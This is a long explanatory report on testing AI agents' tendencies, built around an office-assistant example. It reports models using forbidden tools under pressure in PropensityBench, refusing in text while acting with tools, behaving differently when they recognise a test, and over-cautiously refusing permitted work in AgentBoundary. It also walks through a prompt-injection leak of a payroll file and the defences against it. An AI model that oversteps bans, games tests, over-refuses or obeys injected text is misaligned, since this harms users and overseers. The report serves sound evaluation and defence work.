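2. At the centre (θ = 0), both σ terms equal 0.938, and multiplying them by A gives 1.
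3. At the edge (θ = 1), they are about 0.996 and 0.5, and the result is about 0.57.
4. At θ = 3, they are almost 1 and about 0.0043, and the result is about 0.005.

An assistant at θ = 3 would almost never handle this task properly, however good its bookkeeping. The width of the band matters as much. At θ = 2 the assistant succeeds about 7% of the time on the invoices, but about 83% of the time on a task whose band runs from −3 to 3. Sorting mail into folders might be such a task, because the employee can easily undo a wrong guess. The same assistant could therefore be suitable for sorting mail but not for handling invoices. If the upper limit of the band goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary capability curve.

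To try the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built four sets of about 250 multiple-choice questions. The sets covered a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect the tendency. GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question from written guidelines. Twelve language models, including GPT-4o, o1 and open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then answered the questions. Each model answered once without special instructions and seven more times under instructions that ranged from one extreme of the tendency to the other.

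In most cases the measured tendency followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. Exceptions included Nvidia's Nemotron, which had a correlation of 0.12 on introversion. The models also differed without such instructions. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the extreme of risk-seeking.

The researchers then checked whether tendencies help predict which questions a model gets right. They used 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model did best by acknowledging when it had no answer. For each model, they trained a statistical forecaster on ratings of how much each question required each of 18 kinds of skill. They scored the forecasters by AUROC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding ratings of how much each question called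 for a tendency raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to about 0.69.

They repeated this on six existing benchmarks not designed around a tendency, including law-school and civil-service exams. The gain was 0.019 on a benchmark the forecaster had not trained on. When the forecaster had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

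These gains are small. According to the paper's abstract, propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks, but the forecaster worked from ratings of the questions and did not have a model's score on the earlier sets. The experiment better supports a weaker claim, that knowing how much caution a question calls for helps to predict behaviour. The tasks were also all written questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long jobs, but leave that for future work.

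### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests which tools models use in 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI copying itself, gathering resources or resisting interference). Each scenario gives the agent a job, a task and two tools, either of which would complete the task. The instructions permit one tool, forbid the other and describe the harm the forbidden one would do. The tools are simulated, so nothing dangerous happens.

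Every valid call to the permitted tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's call. The agent then receives up to twelve messages of rising urgency from increasingly senior people. It has up to twelve turns before the first message and up to twelve after each message, for a maximum of 156. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or the messages run out. Each scenario comes in six versions with different kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the agent. The agent's score is the percentage of runs in which it called the forbidden tool.

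Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models. They also repeated the test with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool, while keeping the same warning in the instructions. The table gives the scores of six models:

| Model | Before any pressure | After full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
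| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Before any pressure was applied, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool about equally rarely, so a test without pressure would have rated them the same. Under full pressure, one model's score was more than six times the other's. The tool's name also affected the results, even though the agents had the same description of the harm in both versions. Several models seem to have responded more to an alarming word than to the consequences.

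Misunderstanding the rule explains little of this. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in over 99% of scenarios on average. The reason they most often gave for using it anyway was that the task required it, which fits overreach. These stated reasons are fairly weak evidence about the cause, because they are the models' own accounts and another model categorized them.

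The researchers also compared the scores with a popular ranking of general ability and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that capability and propensity are largely separate. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, but the result does not support the hope that more capable models will overstep less.

The percentages count one use of the forbidden tool the same whether it comes on the first turn or the last. In the runs where the models used it, GPT-4o first did so around the sixth message on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro around the first. The permitted tool also fails in every run, even before the pressure starts, so the agent can only behave correctly by leaving the task unfinished. An office assistant whose payment form works on most days would face this choice much less often, so the percentages should not be read as accident rates.

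Some of the failures may also be mistakes about authority. An agent that receives an urgent message from a board member might conclude that the ban no longer applies, which is a different fault from ignoring a ban it still recognises. Sehwag and colleagues mention other limits, including the stand-in tools and the fixed messages, which don't respond to what the agent says. Four of the tested models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had helped to generate or check the scenarios, and the effect on their scores is unknown. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the models a company would buy today.

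The company could still use this design. It could disable the payment form in a test copy of its systems, leave a forbidden payment method available, and send the assistant increasingly impatient messages about the queue. The company would learn more about how the assistant behaves under pressure from this test than from watching it process another hundred invoices in good conditions.

### Whether questionnaires can stand in for such tests

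Building and running such scenarios takes much more work than describing a situation in a few sentences and asking the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that the answers are a poor guide to how agents behave, because relying on them requires two assumptions. The first is that the model will behave the same way once other software has turned it into an agent, and the second is that the agent will behave the same way across the real situations it meets. The paper concentrates on the first assumption, which it describes as neglected.

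One of its examples concerns an AI that works inside an AI company. In a questionnaire, the model reads that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent at work would learn of the replacement from a cheerful email about an update, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would point out that the news concerned it or give it two answers to choose from. Copying itself would take a series of small actions, each of which might look innocent. The agent would also see the result of each action before choosing the next, and it might have a memory and planning instructions that the questioned model lacked.

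The paper supports this with evidence that models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one is wrong. The most direct evidence comes from tests of the same model with and without tools.

PropensityBench shows that an agent can know a rule and break it. Models were asked whether a tool was allowed, said it was forbidden, and then used it. They weren't asked whether they would use it, so the result doesn't show how well models predict their own behaviour, which is what someone relying on a questionnaire needs to know.

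The best reply is that a questionnaire can be useful without resembling real life. Psychologists ask people about their extraversion because the answers correlate with behavior, and models' answers might too. The paper concedes that this is an open empirical question, that good questionnaires may be valid for chatbots without tools, and that valid ones for agents would be extremely valuable. It also proposes testing an assessment by training models to have a known bad tendency, running them as agents in several kinds of software, and seeing whether the assessment identifies them.

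This seems a fair way to settle the dispute, and for now it leaves the burden of proof on those who rely on questionnaires. Tests with tools should have to pass the same check, because an agent that behaves well in one kind of software may behave badly in another. The paper acknowledges a gap in the check, which assumes that the specially trained models don't adjust their answers to pass.

Until someone has done this work, a questionnaire is probably most useful for deciding what to test next. If a model answers that it would pay a disputed invoice to meet a deadline, the company has good reason to stage that situation with tools, though a reassuring answer wouldn't justify skipping the test.

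### When the agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It affects both questionnaires and tests in which the agent uses tools, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since training may have made the model more careful in situations that look like tests.

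When an assistant can recognise tests, good results are weakened as evidence more than bad ones. Suppose the company stages 100 independent situations in which the assistant could pay a disputed invoice, and it never does. If it recognised none of them as tests, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of such payments is below about 3%. Now suppose it recognised 80 and would have behaved well in those regardless of its usual habits. Only the other 20 are evidence about ordinary work, and the limit rises to about 14%. If it recognised all 100, the clean record is almost no evidence of how it behaves when it believes the work is real.

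Suppose instead that the assistant made ten bad payments in the 100 situations. If it recognised 80 of the situations as tests and behaved well in all of them, the ten bad payments came from the other 20, and the rate in ordinary work could be around 50%. The company was right to worry about the original result, and it should worry more if the assistant recognised the tests.

Bad results can also mislead, though less often. A model that takes a scenario for a game may do things it would avoid if it thought the harm was real. A scenario in which a tool fails every time while board members send increasingly desperate messages could easily look artificial, so PropensityBench's scores might be too high for some models. This should only partly reassure the company, because an agent that behaves badly whenever it suspects a test could also mistake real work for a test.

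METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that models recognising tests is a growing problem, but neither finding shows how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Counts of how often it happens may also be too low if they rely on what a model writes, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

One of PropensityBench's six kinds of pressure is called "evaluation awareness", but it consists of messages suggesting that oversight is weakening, until the chance of anyone noticing a risky action is close to zero. This tests what an agent does when it thinks nobody is watching, not whether it recognises a test, which is what the term usually means. All six kinds of pressure made the models more likely to use the forbidden tool.

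The company can make the assistant less likely to recognize a test by building its tests from old mail and settled disputes, with the usual clutter left in. It can also compare the assistant's behavior in the tests with its behavior during a trial period of real work in which a person approves every payment. If the assistant asks for confirmation on 30% of the test invoices but only 5% of similar real ones, it is probably responding to something about the tests, and the company should give the test results less weight.

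## How tool access changes behaviour that looked safe in conversation

Many safety scores come from conversations in which a tester asks for something harmful or forbidden and checks whether the model refuses. A company might assume a model that won't help with a forbidden payment in conversation also won't make one when it has the tools to do so. Several recent experiments test this assumption by giving a model the same request twice, once as a chatbot and once as an agent with tools.

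### One transfer limit, with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank whose rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into several transfers to get round the limit. They gave 250 requests to two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The requests were ordinary tasks, with no attempt to trick the model. Fifty were plain, and the rest had a complication, such as a claim of authority or arithmetic to do first.

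Each model handled every request in three settings, for a total of 1,500 runs: as a chatbot that could only write, as an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, and as an agent whose forbidden transfers the software blocked. In the table, an agent's attempt at a forbidden transfer counts as a violation whether or not the transfer went through, and a chatbot's advice counts as one if it broke the rules.

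| Kind of request | Llama with tools | Mistral with tools | Mistral as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | none reported |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | none reported |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claim of authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

As a chatbot, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. The paper's results show that Mistral did, contrary to the abstract. In one example, the chatbot declined to move $2,000 because of the limit. Given the same request and access to tools, the agent made two transfers of $1,000, which the second rule forbids.

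The model, the requests and the rules stayed the same, so neither harder requests nor missing rules can explain the difference. The experiment shows that a model that states a limit correctly in conversation can still break it when given tools.

The size of the change is less certain. A chatbot can't make a transfer, so the jump from 0% to 85% partly reflects a different way of counting. Some violations may also reflect a lack of skill, particularly where the request involved arithmetic. The experiment tested only two models, both already old by 2026, on one task in a simulated bank, and even these two differed greatly on plain requests. Llama also broke the rules least often in emergencies, whereas in PropensityBench pressure made models more likely to use a forbidden tool.

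Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%. They conclude that safeguards can hide how often an agent tries to break a rule. That is true in general, but these numbers are weak evidence for it because the 41% comes from the setting in which nothing blocked a transfer. The 41% is also exactly half of 82%, and only half of Llama's 100 runs in this category took place in that setting, so the researchers may have divided the completed transfers by all 100 runs. If they did, using the correct total would raise the completion rate to 82% and remove the gap.

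### Whether seeing the tools is enough

Unlike a chatbot, an agent in the bank experiment could both see the tools and use them. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences by adding a condition in which the model saw the tools but was told to answer in prose. They gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents. In the conditions with tools, they checked whether the model called the functions that the harmful task required.

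Llama 3.1 70B, which Yu and colleagues had also used, refused 89% of the requests in conversation. This fell to 64% when the tools were visible but the model was told to answer in prose, and to 61% when it was told to use them. Most of the fall therefore came from making the tools visible. Across the eight models, refusal rates fell by 16 to 84 percentage points between conversation and tool use, and making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the fall. In a version without a leftover instruction to make tool calls, the share was 23% to 62%.

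Seven of the eight models refused at least 89% of the requests in conversation, so they would have scored about the same on a chat test. With tools, their refusal rates ranged from 10% to 79%. This comparison relies on two different measures, because another model judged the chat replies while software checked for tool calls.

Newer models show the same weakness. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three sets of requests and found fewer refusals with tools in every case. Individual requests sometimes showed the opposite effect. On one set, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 124 requests only when it had tools, compared with 264 that it refused only when it had none.

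A model can also refuse a request in its written reply while carrying it out with tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with tools for handling sensitive records, and all six sometimes did this. When GPT-5.2's instructions encouraged it to use its tools, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden tool call. Anyone reading only the replies would have counted those runs as safe.

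Researchers don't yet know where the gap comes from. Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell which stage of training causes it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that training on written refusals alone sometimes reduces harmful tool calls too. In three models, it reduced harmful calls while preserving at least 95% of harmless ones, but two others stopped making tool calls even for harmless requests.

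### Real tools and honest users

Most people who use an office assistant don't ask for anything harmful, so *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks in which an honest user makes a reasonable request that the agent could carry out unsafely. Its 356 tasks involve a real web browser, command line and file system, and a messaging tool, in an isolated environment with local copies of websites. Language models play the colleagues and customers. A script checks the final state of the files and websites, and GPT-4.1 reviews the whole run to catch unsafe attempts that failed.

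Some agents never reached the risky part of a task, often because they couldn't log in or navigate a website. The table gives GPT-4.1's verdicts, first as a share of all tasks and then as a share of those in which the agent reached that part.

| Model | Did not reach the risky part | Unsafe, all tasks | Unsafe, risky part reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 29.6% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 30.6% | 51.2% |
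| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 34.3% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 33.5% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 32.1% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 41.3% | 72.7% |

Even with honest users, the models acted unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks in which they reached the risky part. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest rate, 86%, but its rate was only 30% when the user was openly malicious. o3-mini acted unsafely in 81% of tasks with malicious users. Claude's training seems to have taught it to recognise bad requests better than bad ways of carrying out good ones. When the user was honest but a simulated colleague had harmful aims, the models' rates ranged from 45% to 69%.

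In one task, a user asked for a software feature that needed a secret key for an outside service. GPT-4o wrote the key directly into the code, where anyone who could read the code would see it. The user had asked only for a working feature, but a careful programmer would have kept the key elsewhere without being told. An office assistant could make a similar mistake by attaching the whole payroll file to an email when the recipient needs a single figure.

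Like PropensityBench's scores, these percentages describe models from 2025 or earlier and are not accident rates, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues built a risk into every task.

### Permitted work that looks dangerous

An agent can avoid unsafe actions by refusing anything that looks suspicious, but then it also refuses legitimate work. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested for this by writing four versions of each task. The versions use the same tools and much the same steps, but differ in how risky the task looks and whether the agent has permission to do it. An office example might involve the payroll file:

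- **Looks routine and is permitted.** The assistant sends the monthly payroll total to the finance director.
- **Looks risky but is permitted.** It sends every employee's salary and bank details to an outside auditor, whose authorisation is on file.
- **Looks routine but is forbidden.** It makes "the usual monthly upload", which would send those details to somebody with no right to them.
- **Openly harmful.** It publishes the salaries to embarrass the staff.

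A well-behaved agent completes the second task and stops at the third. To tell them apart, it has to check the authorisation and the destination, because alarming words in the request are a poor guide. Yang and colleagues ran 1,000 such groups of four tasks on 17 combinations of model and software. The table gives seven of the results:

| Model | Completed permitted work that looked risky | Acted safely on forbidden work that looked routine |
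|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 has an excellent safety score, but it failed more than two thirds of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Results from the two Qwen models suggest that such failures are often due to caution. The uncensored version completed 90% of these tasks and the ordinary version 37%, so the ordinary version probably has the skill to complete many more. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed about twice as many of the permitted ones, so a model can be this safe without being so cautious.

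The software around the model also affects its behaviour. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the permitted, risky-looking tasks in OpenClaw, a program that pushes the agent to keep using its tools until it finishes. Its safety score on the forbidden tasks stayed the same. Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to revise the agent's reasoning before each action, which raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 57.8%. Its safety score on the routine-looking forbidden tasks again did not fall, but its score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

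*AgentBoundary* used simulated tools, and language models judged the results. Human raters came within one point of the judges' safety scores in 97% of comparisons, but the scale has only four points, and a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail. The forbidden tasks also started out as openly harmful requests, so they are weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when an honest user forgets to mention something, such as that an invoice is in dispute.

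### When inability passes for safety

SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, acted safely on 79% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks, mostly because it was unable to do much. *AgentBoundary* also measured how often each model handled a task correctly, and a proper refusal of a harmful task could count as correct. SmolLM3 handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly, so it can't have properly refused many of the forbidden ones.

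Suppose a company runs two agents 100 times each on tasks that contain a risky choice, such as whether to pay a disputed invoice:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the choice | 40 | 90 |
| Unsafe runs | 20 | 27 |
| Unsafe, as a share of all runs | 20% | 27% |
| Unsafe, as a share of runs that reached the choice | 50% | 30% |

Agent A looks safer over all the runs. But when it reaches the choice, it acts unsafely half the time, while agent B does so less than a third of the time. The two rates are related as follows:

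P(unsafe) = P(reaches the choice) × P(unsafe, given that it reaches the choice)

This gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for agent A and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for agent B. Agent A's overall rate is lower only because it fails to reach the choice in 60 runs.

The overall rate estimates how often the agent, as it is now, would act unsafely on tasks like these. The conditional rate shows what it tends to do when it has the choice, so it is better evidence about alignment and a better guide to what happens after an upgrade. If a better model or a repaired login let agent A reach the choice in 90 runs, and its conditional rate stayed the same, it would act unsafely in 45 of them.

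In OpenAgentSafety, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 34.3% of all tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in 32.1%, which makes DeepSeek-R1 look slightly safer. The order reverses among tasks in which the agent reached the risky part, where the rates were 52.6% for GPT-5 and 62.8% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was lower because it failed to reach that part much more often than GPT-5 did.

A conditional rate depends on correctly identifying the runs that reached the risky part. Vijayvargiya and colleagues asked people to check a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs. GPT-4.1 had judged that 42% never reached the risky part, but the human raters judged that only 21% didn't. They also rated 72% of the runs unsafe, twice GPT-4.1's figure. The reversal between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 is therefore only as reliable as GPT-4.1's judgement of their runs.

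The runs that reach the choice may also differ between agents. Perhaps agent A gets through only the simplest tasks, and the warning about the dispute is harder to notice in those. A fairer test would start both agents at the same point, with the invoice open and the warning on file.

Results also depend on which runs the testers leave out. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden tool call in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, the rates for all six fell to between 11% and 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools. But in most of their tasks, using a tool to look up the data was itself the forbidden act, so a run without tool calls may have been a correct refusal. When testers calculate a rate from only some of the runs, they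 should leave out only those that ended before the agent had a choice.

### Harder tasks and hidden purposes

Weak agents may look safer as tasks become harder if they get lost before reaching the risky choice. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, studied this with 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. The harmful tasks came in three lengths and three levels of concealment, from an open request to one hidden inside a plausible piece of work. The researchers gave the tasks to eight models with simulated tools.

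Better concealment lowered refusal rates for nearly every model at every task length. The effect of length was irregular, and several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox". They argue that the longer tasks were too difficult for the agents to plan, and that the resulting failures looked like refusals but didn't reflect more careful judgement.

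Ma and colleagues also ran a version that supplied the right tool at each step, so the agent only had to fill in the details. Refusals rose from 78% to 91% for GPT-5, from 39% to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 27% to 70% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They take this to mean that having to choose tools weakens an agent's safety. The ready-made list of tools might also have made the harmful purpose more obvious.

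This result complicates the paradox because apparent refusals increased when planning became easier. If they came mainly from failed planning, they should have decreased. The work of planning may make some agents overlook the harm and make others fail before they can do any. Evaluators can't separate these two effects in a refusal rate without checking why each run stopped.

The models could recognise harm. When Ma and colleagues asked them beforehand whether a task might be harmful, the models gave a probability above 99%. During a long task, an agent may not assess whether the task is harmful.

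GPT-5 also tended to refuse later than DeepSeek-V3.1. It refused 19% of tasks before taking any action and another 57% after it had started, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 51% at the outset and 6% later. A tester who looked only at the first response would rate DeepSeek-V3.1 much safer, although GPT-5 refused more tasks overall. Some of GPT-5's late refusals may have been failures of planning, but it still carried out a smaller share of the harmful steps, 14% on average against 30%. The value of a late refusal by an office assistant depends on whether it has already done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

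## When a message or file tells the agent what to do

Much of what the office assistant reads comes from outside the company, and any supplier, customer or stranger can send it mail containing requests. Prompt injection is text that somebody puts in material the agent reads and that the agent treats as an instruction. If the mail contains such text, an employee can set off a leak of the payroll file by asking for something harmless, such as a summary of the morning's messages.

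### One stream of text

The office assistant's instructions and the emails it opens reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions wherever they occur in this sequence and can't reliably judge their importance by where they came from. The software can label each part, and developers train models to give some sources priority, but the model still has to interpret the labels, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

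Willison, a programmer, named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed by a visitor as if it were a command. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to keep the two apart.

Willison also complains that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its developer forbids. A company with honest staff has little to fear from jailbreaking, but prompt injection can still affect it because the attacker is outside the company and the employee is one of the victims.

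### From incoming mail to outgoing data

A leak could run through the office assistant like this:

1. An outsider sends the company an email that contains, among ordinary text, an instruction to collect private files and send them to an outside address.
2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant opens the message, and the software adds its contents to the text the model reads.
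3. The model's next output is a search of the shared drive for the payroll file. The employee didn't ask for this, but the assistant has permission to read the drive, so the software runs the search.
4. The software adds the payroll file to the text.
5. The model proposes an email with the file attached. The assistant also has permission to send mail, so the software sends it.
6. The model writes the summary, and the employee gets the reply she expected.

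The outsider did not need a password because every tool call used the company's own login. An attacker also does not have to choose a target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models, explains that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and 1% of them obey the text, the attacker hijacks about 100.

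### Three explanations and their remedies

The leak could count as a failure of capability, of alignment or of control, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

If the problem is capability, the model couldn't tell the employee's instruction from the outsider's, much as it might misread a scan. The remedy is better training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built for this purpose. OpenAI trains its models to resist the attacks this system finds.

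However, a larger collection of attacks doesn't always make training more effective. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which two automated attackers targeted the same small model across 560 tasks. One found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think much of the larger collection repeated the same few attacks in different words. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because simple attacks already worked on them.

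More reasoning doesn't reliably help a model resist attacks. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.8 think before acting, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding tests but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser tests. If the model were simply reading carelessly, extra thinking would probably have helped in both.

An assistant that handles mail has to act on some requests from outsiders. If a supplier asks for a copy of last month's statement, the employee probably wants the supplier to have it. Even a model that always knew who had written what would still have to judge which requests the employee would want it to meet. That is harder than knowing who wrote them, and it is partly a question of alignment.

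The alignment explanation is that the assistant served someone other than its user. Under Christiano's rule, this explanation needs some evidence that the assistant knew whose instruction it was following, because if it believed the employee had written the instruction, it was still trying to do what she wanted. The company could rerun the task and ask the assistant who wrote each instruction. If it correctly names the outsider and obeys anyway, confusion about the author doesn't explain why it obeyed, though the question might also make the assistant more cautious.

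Developers classify prompt injection in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports injection results under robustness but describes training against injection under alignment, alongside teaching the model common sense in agentic work. Anthropic reports its injection results in a chapter on agentic safety, separate from its alignment assessment.

One of OpenAI's tests shows that an agent can engage with outside text without obeying it. The agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure is weak evidence of how often Sol would follow such instructions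 in ordinary work.

One remedy that fits the alignment explanation is to train the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. The researchers in Help Net Security's report did this with a system called PIPETTE. The agent only has to judge whether, for example, opening the payroll file helps to summarise the mail, without deciding which sentences are instructions. This check should work less well when the request is vague. If the employee tells the assistant to deal with whatever has come in, almost any action could seem to serve her request.

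The control explanation is that the system let one component read private data, take in outside text and send messages. Removing any one of these permissions would have stopped the leak, whether the model was confused or served the wrong person. The model would still be as easy to mislead, though, and an assistant that can't send messages might still give the employee a false summary if an email contained instructions to do so. The advantage of this remedy is that the company can apply it without waiting for a better model.

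### Which permission to give up

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to find the private data and send it out. The office assistant has all three as soon as the company connects it to the mailbox, because it can then read private messages, receive mail from strangers and send replies.

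Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar analysis into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting afresh should not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

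Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changing state, such as making payments or deleting files. If the company stops the assistant from sending anything out but still lets it pay invoices, it removes one of Willison's ingredients and makes the payroll file much safer. But a malicious email could still cause a payment to the wrong account, so the Rule of Two would require a check on payments as well.

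| What the company gives up | How the assistant would work | Use lost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text | It reads mail from colleagues and invoices that staff have checked | It can't sort the general inbox or answer new customers | A colleague forwards a stranger's message |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It answers enquiries from public information, with no access to the drive, old mail or bank | It can't match invoices to orders or pay them | It sends customers false messages in the company's name |
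| Acting without approval | It reads everything and drafts replies and payments for a person to approve | Staff spend time on approvals, and urgent work waits | The person approves a bad draft without reading it |

The company would probably choose the last option, because the assistant can't do the bookkeeping without both invoices and orders. Under Willison's analysis, the company would have to do more than disable outgoing mail, because any tool that contacts an outside server can send data out, even one that only loads an image. Under Meta's rule, the assistant would also need approval to make payments and change files. The company's earlier idea of requiring approval only above €500 would not be enough, since the assistant could still make any number of smaller payments without approval.

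Meta's own example is less strict about mail. Its hypothetical Email-Bot may send messages to trusted recipients without approval, while a person checks the rest. The office assistant could likewise answer known suppliers by itself if it can't edit the list of suppliers. This would save much of the lost time.

An approval rule also works better when the software enforces it than when it is only written in the model's instructions. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, but relies on the model to follow it. In workplace tests with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, the policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks didn't fall.

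Because the Rule of Two applies to a session, the company could also divide the work. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The office assistant could read the morning's mail and then open the drive, with sending disabled from then on. The company would still have to watch what passes from one session to the next. If the assistant saves its notes on a stranger's email and later reads them in a session where it can send mail, the notes may bring the stranger's text into that session.

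Meta states that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also doesn't protect against false information in an honest-looking message. If an invoice lists a false account number, an assistant that processes it correctly will propose paying the wrong person, even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction.

### How testers measure resistance

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A low rate can be misleading because email is cheap and an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

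P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same calculation explains Willison's view that a filter which catches 95% of attacks has failed, since someone who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting one through.

Real attempts are usually not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. Some situations are evidently much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each situation will succeed at least once in only about 43% of them. The average understates the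 risk for a company whose set-up is in the vulnerable half.

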